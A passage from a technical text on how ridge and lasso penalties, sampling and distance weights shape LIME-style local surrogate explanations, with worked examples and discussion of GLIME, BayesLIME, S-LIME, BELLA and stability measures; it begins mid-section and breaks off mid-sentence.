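Units have a similar effect on raw numerical features. Measuring debts in hundredths of annual income instead of tenths multiplies their variance by 100, so the penalty shrinks their credit less, unless the software standardises the columns first.

Correlated columns complicate matters further, because ridge then shrinks combinations of features. For two features with equal variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the sum of their coefficients has the factor

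$$\frac{Wv(1+\rho)}{Wv(1+\rho)+\lambda},$$

and the difference between them has the same factor with $1-\rho$ in place of $1+\rho$. A high correlation leaves the sum almost intact but shrinks the difference.

For the bank's model that uses total debts and ignores the card balance, suppose the least-squares coefficients are 0.20 and 0, with $\rho = 0.95$, $Wv = 20$ and $\lambda = 1$. Ridge keeps 97.5 per cent of the coefficients' sum and half of their difference, so it gives 0.148 for debts and 0.048 for the card balance. An independent third feature with a coefficient of 0.16 would shrink only to 0.152 and rank above debts. If the two columns always changed together, ridge would split the credit equally between them in every run.

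### Why two studies disagree about the default penalty

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports that LIME's default ridge regression gives results indistinguishable from ordinary least squares. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) argues that the penalty dominates LIME's fit and pushes its explanations towards zero. Both claims are consistent with the shrinkage factor because they concern very different values of $W$.

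For a table with ten numerical columns, 5,000 samples and the default bandwidth, the expected total weight $W$ is about 2,600. Each feature stays in the instance's bin with an effective probability of 0.27, so $v = 0.27 \times 0.73 \approx 0.196$ and $Wv \approx 506$. The penalty therefore multiplies each coefficient by $506/507 \approx 0.998$, a reduction of about 0.2%, which is far too small to see in a plot of repeated runs.

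*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also reports an experiment on a linear model with a bandwidth of 10 and 5,000 samples. Changing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 made no visible difference, but $\lambda = 1000$ clearly shrank the coefficients. The formula predicts a factor of a little under one half for $\lambda = 1000$.

Tan and colleagues study images, and write the weight of a copy with $m$ masked regions as

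$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.25 .$$

Each masked region multiplies a copy's weight by $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. The sampler masks each region with probability one half, so with 20 regions a typical copy has ten masked regions and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Over 1,000 samples, the expected value of $Wv$ is about $10^{-10}$, and so is the shrinkage factor. The instance's own row has a weight of 1, but the regression can't estimate an effect from one unaltered image alone.

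This calculation also shows why these explanations change from run to run. When $\lambda$ is overwhelmingly large, a region's coefficient is approximately the weighted sum of the drops in the model's output over the copies that mask it. The closest copy outweighs more distant ones by a factor of millions. With 20 regions and 1,000 samples, the closest copy typically has three masked regions, and those regions rank first in the explanation if masking them lowered the output. A new run usually has a different closest copy.

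The LIME repository uses different weights from those in this argument. Its image explainer uses the cosine distance by default, so a half-masked copy gets a weight of 0.50 for any number of regions. With 20 regions and 1,000 samples, the total weight is about 500, $Wv$ is about 125, and the shrinkage factor is 0.99. With the text defaults, the factor is about 0.998.

Tan and colleagues state in an appendix that they used Euclidean distance, following a recommendation for image data. SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* confirms that LIME's creators recommend this distance for images. But the recommendation comes from their 2016 paper, while the bandwidth of 0.25 comes from the software, which pairs it with cosine distance. The Euclidean distance to a copy with ten masked regions is 3.2, while cosine distances between flags never exceed 1. The software's weight function also has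 an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which would change $e^{-16}$ to $e^{-8}$ per masked region, but the shrinkage factor would still be below one millionth.

The penalty therefore dominates when an analyst combines a Euclidean distance with a bandwidth meant for cosine distances, but not in the package's default image explanations. Mismatching the two is an easy mistake. The documentation for DEEL's version of LIME warns users to adapt the bandwidth to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all the similarities will be close to zero, leading to poor results or invalid numbers. With that version's default sample size and ridge constant, $Wv$ could not exceed 37.5 for independent flags even if every sample had full weight, so the penalty would remove at least 5 per cent of each coefficient.

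A bandwidth that is too wide makes the penalty harmless but leaves the fit almost unweighted. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* sets the bandwidth to 25 for images, the same value as for tables. With cosine distances, this gives every copy a weight above 0.999.

### GLIME: sampling where the weights are high

Tan and colleagues recommend sampling directly from the weighted distribution. Their version for masked regions, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each region independently with probability

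$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives every copy a weight of 1. If the original penalty is $\lambda$, the equivalent problem has the penalty $\lambda/Z$, where $Z$ is the average weight under the old sampler. With the penalty adjusted in this way, the expected shrinkage is exactly the same as before, because $nZ = W$. Direct sampling makes the estimate more precise, but it reduces the shrinkage only if the analyst leaves $\lambda$ at its old value. For 20 regions with $\sigma = 0.25$, $Z$ is about one millionth, so leaving $\lambda$ unchanged amounts to making the penalty a million times weaker. The two methods still have the same limit with unlimited samples, since a fixed ridge constant then becomes negligible in both.

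The table shows the expected shrinkage factors for 20 regions, 1,000 samples and a ridge constant of 1, using the weights in Tan and colleagues' formula.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Probability of keeping a region | Factor, LIME with these weights | Factor, GLIME-Binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.00002 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

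At bandwidths of 0.5 and 1, direct sampling removes nearly all of the shrinkage. At 0.25 it doesn't, because the sampler almost never masks anything. A run of 1,000 copies would usually contain no altered image, so the regression would return zero for every region.

The paper also compares the numbers of samples that guarantee a given accuracy $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For LIME, its appendix proves a bound proportional to

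$$\epsilon^{-2}\,d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta),$$

although the theorem in the main text states a larger one, with $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$. The bound for GLIME-Binomial is the appendix's expression without the factor $2^{4d}$, which for 20 regions is about $10^{24}$. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, so their ratio does not prove that LIME needs $10^{24}$ times as many samples. GLIME's bound is also far too large to use at the narrowest bandwidth, where $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone is about $10^{28}$. The argument about how rarely LIME draws a nearby copy is better evidence for direct sampling than either bound.

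In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues chose one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes and explained the predictions of two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. They repeated each explanation with ten random seeds and listed the 20 regions with the largest coefficients each time. They then measured the overlap between lists as the number of shared regions divided by the number that appeared in either list. On ResNet18 at $\sigma = 0.25$, LIME's overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

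An overlap of 0.4 means that two runs share about 11 of their 20 regions. This may be little better than chance, because two random lists of 20 from an image with 40 regions share ten on average, for an overlap of about 0.33. Removing LIME's penalty improved its stability only slightly, whereas removing the distance weights helped much more. This fits the explanation above, in which the ranking depends on a few nearby copies and the penalty mainly affects the sizes.

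With 1,024 samples, GLIME's binomial version had an overlap of 0.998 at a bandwidth of $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.77 at 0.5, 0.73 at 1 and 0.66 at 5. By the published formula, the near-perfect score at the narrowest bandwidth could come from explanations in which every region has a coefficient of zero and the software always breaks the ties in the same way. But such constant explanations would agree perfectly at any sample size, and the overlap at this bandwidth was only 0.952 with 128 samples. The code may therefore have used a different effective bandwidth.

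The result at $\sigma = 5$ is probably the best guide to LIME's default image explanations, because at that bandwidth GLIME-Binomial samples almost exactly as LIME does and LIME's weights are fairly flat, as they are with the default cosine distance. An overlap of 0.66 means that two runs share about 16 of their top 20 regions. This is much more stable than the headline result for LIME, but about four of the 20 regions still differ between runs.

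Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normal noise to the input instead of masking regions, so it needs no reference value. Its overlap stayed near 0.91 with 1,024 samples at all four bandwidths. Without a penalty it estimates the average gradient, as SmoothGrad does, so it measures something different from LIME with masked regions. When Tan and colleagues ran LIME with six different reference values (five plain colours and the region's average colour), the overlap in the single top region stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Some of that disagreement probably comes from random sampling, because they ran LIME with the same narrow bandwidth.

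They also asked ten people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, giving LIME an average of 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, giving LIME an average of 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. These ratings suggest that participants found GLIME more useful, but they had no independent knowledge of which regions the network had used.

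### Ridge as a prior, and intervals for the coefficients

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty expresses a belief about the coefficients before any query. Suppose that the analyst treats each output as the surrogate's prediction plus normal noise with variance $s^2/\pi_i$, so that a copy with a low weight counts as a noisy observation. Suppose also that each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The most probable coefficients are then the ridge coefficients with

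$$\lambda = \frac{s^2}{\tau^2} .$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a ridge constant of 1 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.1, which means that the analyst expects most features to change a probability by less than 0.2. For independent features and a known $s$, the uncertainty that remains in a coefficient after the queries has the variance

$$\frac{s^2}{Wv_j + \lambda} .$$

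Ordinary ridge regression gives only the centre of this distribution. BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2021), also gives a credible interval for each coefficient. It estimates the noise variance along with the coefficients, and its prior sets each coefficient's variance equal to the noise variance, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

The interval's width can show when the data contributed little. With $s = 0.1$ and the default settings for ten columns, a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.009 on either side of the coefficient. With Tan and colleagues' image weights, it would extend about 0.2 on either side of zero. The reader could then see that the zero comes from the prior and that a sizeable effect is still possible. This works only if $s$ is realistic. When the method estimates $s$ from weighted errors, weights near zero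 make even large errors count for very little, so the interval can be far too narrow.

A narrow interval also doesn't show whether a straight line fits the model well. In the running example, where the surrogate misses each output by 0.075, 5,000 equally weighted random samples give the third word an interval from about 0.146 to 0.154. Deleting that word lowers the model's output by 0.30, which is far outside the interval, and more samples would only narrow the interval around 0.15.

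### Measures of stability

If a stability score uses the average absolute difference between the coefficients from two runs, a stronger ridge penalty will improve it, because shrinking the coefficients also shrinks their differences. Measures based on ranks avoid this problem, but they cannot detect uniform shrinkage, since even multiplying every coefficient by one millionth leaves the top 20 features unchanged.

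Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure that considers how clearly the features differ. They explain the same instance 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and compute the distance between any two distributions $p$ and $q$ as

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)} .$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is *$k$-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart. A user can see from $k$ how far down the list the order is reliable, which an average over the whole ranking does not show.

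Conti and colleagues applied the measure to 50 instances from each of four tabular data sets. For random forests, SHAP's $k$ was at least as large as LIME's on every instance from the customer-churn and diabetes data, on 96 per cent from the mobile-phone data and on 74 per cent from the heart-disease data. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP gave almost identical scores in every run, so its features separated perfectly.

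They prove that if an explainer's scores converge to true effects that all differ, neighbouring features in the ranking become perfectly separable. The converse does not hold, because an explainer that always returned the same wrong scores, all different from one another, would also get the highest possible $k$. A low $k$ can be correct. In the running example, the third and fourth words have identical effects, so their distributions overlap in any fair explanation and $k$ cannot exceed three.

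Another kind of stability concerns small changes to the input. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) add noise in proportion to each numerical value, as rounding or late reporting might, and measure how much the explanation changes. They divide the average change by the size of the original explanation and subtract the result from 1 to get a score. Both the change and the size give more weight to the features that ranked highest originally. With 20 features, the top five receive 63.5 per cent of the weight. Dividing by the explanation's size means that uniform shrinkage cannot improve the score.

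Tabular LIME can do well on such a test for reasons unrelated to the model. Its limit coefficients depend on the instance only through its bins, so an applicant's explanation stays the same if noise doesn't move her into different bins, even when the noise sharply changes the bank model's prediction. A good explanation of the model's local behaviour should change when that behaviour does.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 network's classifications of scanned invoices, budgets and forms, varying how LIME divided each page into regions. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs. To check the rankings against the network, they restored regions to a black page in order of importance (insertion) and removed them from the original page in the same order (deletion). A good ranking makes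 the network's confidence rise quickly under insertion, giving a high score, and fall quickly under deletion, giving a low score.

| Regions | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC, compact patches of similar pixels | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes plus the remaining background | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
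| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The grid gave the most stable rankings, but text boxes scored better on both insertion and deletion. Adding the background as a region gave more stable rankings than SLIC but much worse insertion and deletion scores. These scores depend on the number and size of the regions, so the comparisons do not measure recovery directly. They do show that a more repeatable ranking can be a poorer guide to the network's output.

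Telnoff and colleagues fitted all these surrogates without a penalty, so ridge shrinkage cannot explain why Quickshift was unstable. Stability generally fell as the number of regions rose, because each surrogate then had to estimate more coefficients from the same samples.

They also looked for a known shortcut in this data set, where identification codes printed on the pages reveal the document's class. The text-box explanations ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15 pages, the SLIC explanations ranked it among their top five regions only five times, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The comparison favours the text-box method because it covers only pages where that method ranked the code first. But even a perfectly repeatable SLIC explanation could hide the code, because the code has no coefficient of its own if a patch merges it with the surrounding page.

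## When does a lasso pick the features the model uses?

An explanation fitted with ridge alone lists every feature, whereas a lasso sets some coefficients to zero and leaves those features out. Readers can safely assume that the model ignores the omitted features only if the penalty, the sampler and the model meet certain conditions, but most will assume it anyway.

### The soft-threshold rule

Lasso software usually minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty:

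$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z'_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| .$$

As with ridge, uncorrelated flags split this into a separate problem for each feature. If flag $j$ has variance $v_j$ and covariance $c_j$ with the model's output, the part that involves $\beta_j$ is

$$\tfrac12 v_j\beta_j^2 - c_j\beta_j + \lambda|\beta_j| .$$

Suppose $c_j$ is positive. For positive $\beta_j$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta_j = (c_j - \lambda)/v_j$. If $c_j$ is no larger than $\lambda$, this value is not positive, and the minimum lies at zero. Negative covariances work the same way with the signs reversed. With $b_j = c_j/v_j$ for the least-squares slope, the solution is

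$$\beta_j = \operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max\!\Bigl(|b_j| - \frac{\lambda}{v_j},\; 0\Bigr).$$

Ridge multiplies each slope by a factor, whereas the lasso subtracts a fixed amount, $\lambda/v_j$, from the size of each slope and stops at zero. Statisticians call the lasso's rule *soft thresholding*. It shrinks large slopes by a small proportion and sets any slope no larger than $\lambda/v_j$ in size to zero.

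In the running example, $f(z) = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3z_4$, and a sampler that keeps each word with probability $q$ gives least-squares slopes of 0.5, 0.2, $0.3q$, $0.3q$ and 0. Each flag has variance $q(1-q)$, so with $\lambda = 0.04$ and $q = 1/2$ the threshold is $0.04/0.25 = 0.16$. The lasso keeps the first two words, with slopes of 0.34 and 0.04, but sets the slopes of the third and fourth to zero because their least-squares slopes are only 0.15, even though the model uses both words. The table gives the results for other values of $q$ with the same penalty.

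| $q$ | Threshold $\lambda/v$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ and $z_4$, each | $z_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.287 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.213 | 0.287 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $q = 0.70$, and at no other value in the table, the lasso picks exactly the four words the model uses. At 0.75 it keeps the phrase and drops the second word, and at 0.90 it keeps only the first word, even though samples with $q = 0.90$ are closest to the original message. When nearly every word stays, each flag hardly varies, so its covariance with the output is small and the penalty outweighs it.

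All the mistakes in the table are omissions. The unused fifth word has zero covariance with the output at every $q$, so the lasso gives it a coefficient of zero at any positive penalty. With independent flags and unlimited samples, a lasso can miss features the model uses but cannot add features the model ignores. A smaller penalty would fix these omissions, since at $q = 1/2$ any $\lambda$ below 0.0375 keeps all four words. It would not help with features whose slope is exactly zero, as in exclusive-or.

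The rule also disadvantages rare categories. A flag that equals 1 in 1 per cent of samples has a variance of about 0.01, so a slope of 0.30 gives it a covariance of 0.003. A flag that equals 1 in half the samples has a covariance of 0.025 with a slope of only 0.10, so it stays in the surrogate under a penalty eight times as large. If the software first divides each column by its standard deviation, the two values become 0.030 and 0.050, which are closer but still favour the common flag.

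### Selecting first and refitting afterwards

Ribeiro and colleagues set the number of features, $K$, instead of choosing $\lambda$ directly. Their procedure, K-lasso, starts with a penalty large enough to make every coefficient zero, then lowers it and takes the first $K$ features whose coefficients become nonzero. It then discards the shrunken coefficients and refits those features by least squares. LIME's software makes this selection in its optional "lasso_path" mode.

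With independent flags, features enter the lasso in order of their absolute covariance with the output as $\lambda$ falls. In the running example at $q = 1/2$, the first word enters at $\lambda = 0.125$, the second at 0.05, and the third and fourth together at 0.0375. With $K = 2$, the refit gives slopes of 0.5 and 0.2, which match the model's terms exactly, whereas the lasso alone at $\lambda = 0.04$ gave 0.34 and 0.04. Refitting corrects the slopes of the selected words, but it cannot recover the third and fourth words, which the lasso left out.

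A fixed $K$ can also produce false entries when it exceeds the number of features the model uses. The procedure fills the remaining places with unused features, because their covariances in a finite sample are never exactly zero. The refit uses the same samples as the selection, so a feature selected by chance keeps its accidental slope. An analyst who can still query the model could avoid this by refitting on fresh perturbed samples, where that slope would usually shrink towards zero.

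The KernelSHAP software selects features in a similar way. The theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* sets the penalty to zero, because only the unpenalised regression returns Shapley values exactly, but the paper's experiments use a "debiased" lasso, which corrects for the shrinkage. One experiment explains a decision tree that uses only 3 of 100 features, and tracks the estimate for one feature over 200 repeated runs at each sample size. The estimates became accurate with fewer queries than an older sampling method needed, particularly with the penalty. A lasso should help most in this situation, since an unpenalised regression has to estimate 97 slopes that are all zero.

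According to SHAP's documentation, users can set the number of features, set $\lambda$, or use a statistical criterion (AIC or BIC) to balance fit against the number of features. Before version 0.47.0, the default used AIC when the samples covered less than 20 per cent of all possible combinations, and applied no penalty otherwise. The current default keeps ten features, whatever the model.

That default can change the credit substantially, because the values must still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. Suppose a model adds 0.05 for each of 20 features, so that every Shapley value is 0.05. With ten features allowed, the regression assigns 0.10 to each of ten features and zero to the rest, and sampling noise determines which ten. Even in a table with eleven columns, one feature is assigned zero, although the software could compute every Shapley value exactly,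 since there are only 2,048 combinations of flags, fewer than the default number of samples.

### Conditions for finding the right set

Statisticians have worked out when a lasso recovers the *support*, the set of features with non-zero true slopes. Their results assume that the output is a linear function plus random noise. A local surrogate usually has no random noise, because most models return the same output for the same input. Its errors come from interactions and curvature instead, which take the place of noise in the analysis.

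Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, prove a counterpart of the soft-threshold rule for correlated columns as a step towards a result on stability. Their rule uses the residual from a lasso fitted without feature $j$. Provided the lasso has a unique solution, it excludes feature $j$ if and only if the feature's covariance with that residual is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value.

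Correlation can make this test fail for a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the lasso has found exactly the used features, $S$, with the right signs. It has shrunk their slopes, so the remainder still contains some of their effect. An unused feature $k$ that correlates with them also correlates with this remainder, and it stays out only if

$$\bigl|\,C_{kS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\,\bigr| \le 1 ,$$

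where $C_{SS}$ holds the covariances among the used features and $C_{kS}$ those between feature $k$ and the used ones. In words, regress the unused feature on the used ones, give each coefficient a plus or minus according to the sign of that feature's slope in the model, and add them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. The penalty $\lambda$ has cancelled, so no choice of penalty can rescue a case that fails.

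Peng Zhao and Bin Yu named this the *irrepresentable condition* in their 2006 paper *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. They showed that a slightly stricter version, with a fixed margin below 1, makes the lasso find the right features and signs as the number of samples grows. They also showed that the condition itself is nearly necessary.

The lasso can select a feature the model never uses. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, with both features standardised and independent of each other, and let an unused standardised feature $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.6 with each. The correlations total $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and unlimited samples, the lasso returns slopes of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, so the explanation includes $x_3$. If the model were $x_1 - x_2$, the total would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ and the lasso would leave $x_3$ out.

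By contrast, a model that uses one feature and ignores one correlated feature always passes unless the correlation is perfect. The previous section's bank model uses total debts and ignores the card balance, and ridge gave the card balance a weight of 0.048 when their correlation was 0.95. With unlimited samples, a lasso would give it a weight of zero. But the correlation is only 0.05 below 1, so with few samples the card balance could still get a nonzero weight.

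For a surrogate, the correlations depend on the sampler. LIME's tabular sampler draws the columns independently, and its distance weights leave them uncorrelated, so the total is zero apart from sampling noise. Text is less favourable. In a long text, LIME's deletions give any two flags a correlation of $(1/3 - 1/4)/(1/4) = 1/3$ before weighting, since both words stay in a third of the copies instead of a quarter. If the model uses $s$ words and they all raise the score, the total for an unused word is

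$$\frac{s/3}{1 + (s-1)/3} = \frac{s}{s+2} .$$

This is always below 1, so the condition holds. But the margin shrinks from 0.67 for a single word to 0.17 for ten, and with a smaller margin, less noise is enough to make the lasso select a word the model doesn't use. Samples drawn from real data keep the data's correlations, which can violate the condition.

### How many samples, and how large a slope

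The other two conditions concern the size of the slopes and the number of samples, and a rough calculation for independent flags with equal variance $v$ gives both. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of the errors left by the best linear surrogate. In $n$ samples, an unused flag's covariance with those errors is random, with a standard deviation of $r\sqrt{v/n}$. The largest of about $d$ such values is roughly $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times as big, so $\lambda$ has to exceed

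$$r\sqrt{\frac{2v\log d}{n}}$$

to keep all the unused features out. A used feature survives only if its slope exceeds $\lambda/v$ by more than its own sampling error.

Shrinkage adds further errors. Each of the $s$ used slopes falls short by $\lambda/v$, which contributes $\lambda^2/v$ to the variance of the remainder. Putting $r^2 + s\lambda^2/v$ in place of $r^2$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n > 2\Bigl(s + \frac{v r^2}{\lambda^2}\Bigr)\log d .$$

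Even if the model is exactly linear on the flags, so that $r = 0$, the lasso needs about $2s\log d$ samples. Martin Wainwright proved in 2009 that for independent Gaussian columns there is a sharp threshold at about $2s\log(d-s)$ samples. The lasso finds the right support with high probability if it has somewhat more samples than this and the slopes are large enough, and it fails with high probability if it has somewhat fewer.

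A lasso suits long documents mainly because the number of samples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features. If a text has 500 distinct words and the model uses ten of them, the formula for independent columns gives $2 \times 10 \times \log 490 \approx 124$ samples, far below LIME's default of 5,000. Correlated flags raise this number, but it still grows logarithmically.

Interactions are usually the more serious obstacle. For a photograph with 50 regions, 1,000 equally weighted samples and errors of $r = 0.2$, the smallest safe penalty is about 0.009, which moves every slope towards zero by about 0.035. The lasso would nearly always keep a region with a true slope of 0.06 and usually drop one with a true slope of 0.02.

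Features that act together are harder for the lasso to pick, because their interaction both reduces their slopes and adds to the errors. A rule that requires four features to stay in the instance's quartile bins gives each a slope of only about 0.016. With ten columns, 5,000 samples and $r = 0.2$ from the rest of the model, the threshold is 0.014, so chance largely determines whether the explanation mentions any of the four, even when the prediction depends on all of them.

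The theorems assume noise that is independent of the columns, so as stated they do not cover these errors. The errors from an interaction are uncorrelated with each flag, but they are a fixed function of the flags and so not independent of them. For outputs between 0 and 1, averages over independent samples still converge at the same rate, so the dependence on $n$ and $\log d$ still holds, but the exact constants may not.

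Unequal weights $\pi_i$ reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as $(\sum_i\pi_i)^2/\sum_i\pi_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal. With ten numerical columns and 5,000 samples, it is about 4,900 at LIME's default bandwidth of 2.37 and 280 at 0.675. At a bandwidth of 0.5 it is less than 3, which is too few to select even one feature reliably.

These count as recovery results because they compare the selected features with a true set, namely the features with non-zero slopes in the best linear surrogate. That set matches the features the model uses only if averaging over the neighbourhood does not cancel any of their effects.

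### BELLA: a lasso on real neighbours

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, use a lasso on real data, where correlation matters most. Their method explains a numerical prediction from a table of inputs and the model's recorded outputs for them, without any new queries. It sorts the other data points by distance from the instance and tries larger and larger neighbourhoods. On each one, it fits a surrogate in four steps:

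1. Remove features that the other features predict too well. The criterion is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variance that the others explain, and the cut-off is 10.
2. Run lassos with many values of $\lambda$ and measure each one's prediction error by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on four fifths of the neighbours and tests on the rest.
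3. Choose the sparsest lasso whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.
4. Refit the features it selected by least squares.

BELLA keeps the neighbourhood with the highest lower confidence limit on accuracy, which favours both a good fit and many neighbours. It has no random step, so repeated runs give the same answer.

Cross-validation often favours a small penalty because it shrinks useful slopes less and so predicts better, even though it lets in some unused features. The one-standard-error rule in step 3 removes many of these by accepting a slightly higher error, but it can also drop weak features that the model does use. In the running example, dropping the third and fourth words would triple the mean squared error of the refitted surrogate, so with thousands of samples the rule would keep them.

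The lasso needs large enough slopes to pick the right features, but Radulovic and colleagues, citing Candès and Plan (2009), write that its only condition is the absence of highly collinear variables. Their collinearity filter doesn't guarantee the irrepresentable condition either. In the failing example above, the unused $x_3$ has a variance inflation factor of 3.6 and the other two variables have 2.3, so all three pass the filter.

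The filter can also remove a feature the model relies on. Two columns with a correlation of 0.95 both have a factor of at least 10.3. The published algorithm keeps only features below 10, so it would remove total debts along with the card balance.

BELLA's explanations were short in tests on 12 regression data sets, with a neural network as the explained model. On a data set with 81 features, they used 14 on average, compared with 70 for SHAP and all 81 for MAPLE. When Radulovic and colleagues gave LIME the same number of features as BELLA, BELLA's error averaged half of LIME's after rescaling across the data sets. MAPLE's error was less than half of BELLA's.

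BELLA also gave neighbouring points more similar explanations than LIME did, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1 against 0.75, partly because its neighbourhoods are large. On the wind data, BELLA's neighbourhood was always the whole training set, so it essentially fitted one global formula and scored 0.99 for similarity.

None of these measurements compares the selected features with those the network used. Radulovic and colleagues acknowledge that recorded outputs are limited evidence of which features the model used, and note that it "may just as well have thrown a dice". Their method finds features that predict the model's outputs among similar data points, which can include features the model doesn't use but that correlate with ones it does.

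### Nonlinear outputs with Gaussian samples

Many models apply a nonlinear function to a single weighted sum of the features. A logistic regression, for example, passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. For such models, a linear surrogate can recover the relative sizes of the weights even though it fits the curve badly.

The averaged-gradient result from the earlier section on unlimited samples explains why. If $f(a) = h(w^{\top}a)$ for some function $h$ of a single weighted sum, the gradient at every point is $h'(w^{\top}a)\,w$. With Gaussian samples, the least-squares slopes are the average gradient,

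$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h'(w^{\top}a)\bigr]\,w ,$$

so every weight has the same multiplier. The opening section's credit model has weights of 0.5 for debts and 1.0 for missed payments on the log-odds scale. A surrogate fitted to its probabilities on Gaussian samples would give slopes in the same ratio of one to two, whatever the bandwidth.

Yaniv Plan and Roman Vershynin extended this to sparse weights and limited samples in *The Generalized Lasso with Non-linear Observations*. They analysed the form of the lasso that caps the sum of absolute slopes instead of penalising it. With a suitable cap, the error in the estimated slopes falls roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{s\log(d/s)/n}$, as it would for a linear model. The departure from a straight line behaves like extra noise, so more samples are needed but the direction is not biased.

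This recovery result bounds the overall error in the slopes, but it doesn't guarantee that the lasso selects exactly the features the model uses. The lasso must select any feature whose slope is larger than the error bound, but it may miss features with smaller slopes and give small slopes to features the model doesn't use. The result also requires the average of $h'$ to be non-zero. If a fraud score rises whenever a weighted sum is unusually high or unusually low, the slopes on the two sides cancel at the centre, and the surrogate returns zero for every feature.

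The assumptions exclude most of LIME's default explanations. A neural network or a forest rarely depends on a single weighted sum, though it may do so approximately in a small neighbourhood. The samples must also be Gaussian, and 0/1 flags give different results. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $10z_1 + z_2 + z_3$ exceeds 5. If the inputs are flags, only $z_1$ affects the output, so the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, rather than in the ratio 10 to 1 to 1. If each flag marks whether a word is present, the zeros correctly show that deleting the second or third word has no effect, but they don't match the model's weights.

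### Near-ties

A lasso either keeps or drops each feature, so when two candidates are almost equally good, small sampling errors can change which features it keeps. The extreme case is an exact tie, like the one between the third and fourth words of the running example.

A near-tie is more common, and it can make the lasso pick the wrong feature when there are too few samples. Suppose two flags with $q = 1/2$ have slopes of 0.16 and 0.15, and only one place is left on the list. Their covariances with the output are 0.0400 and 0.0375, a gap of $\Delta = 0.0025$. If the remainder at that stage has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated gap has a standard error of about $0.1\sqrt{0.5/n}$. With 1,000 samples this is 0.0022, and the wrong feature enters in about 13 per cent of runs. Two analysts who drew separate samples of this size would get different lists about 23 per cent of the time.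 With 5,000 samples, the wrong feature enters in fewer than 1 per cent of runs.

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the slopes. Limiting mistakes to 5 per cent takes about 2,200 samples here. With slopes of 0.151 and 0.150, it would take about 220,000.

S-LIME, which Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang introduced in 2021, uses this calculation to decide when to stop sampling. It builds the explanation one feature at a time along the lasso path. At each step, it compares the two best candidates and uses the central limit theorem to test whether the better one would probably be selected again with fresh samples. If the evidence is too weak, it draws more samples and repeats the test, so the sample size adapts to the model and the instance. Exact ties never pass the test, so the procedure also needs an upper limit on the number of samples.

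The test measures only repeatability. When it passes, another run should select the same features in the same order, but both runs estimate the same limit, which depends on the bins, bandwidth and reference values the analyst chose. In the earlier example of a rule on debts and requested loan, S-LIME with the default neighbourhood would confirm debts as the leading feature, although changing the applicant's debts alone has no effect.

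### Adding noise to measure the doubt

Craig and colleagues accept that borderline features will come and go, and report how often each one does. Their method, local distillation, replaces the opaque model with local linear models instead of explaining it afterwards. A flexible "teacher" guides a separate lasso for each new case $x^*$, which minimises

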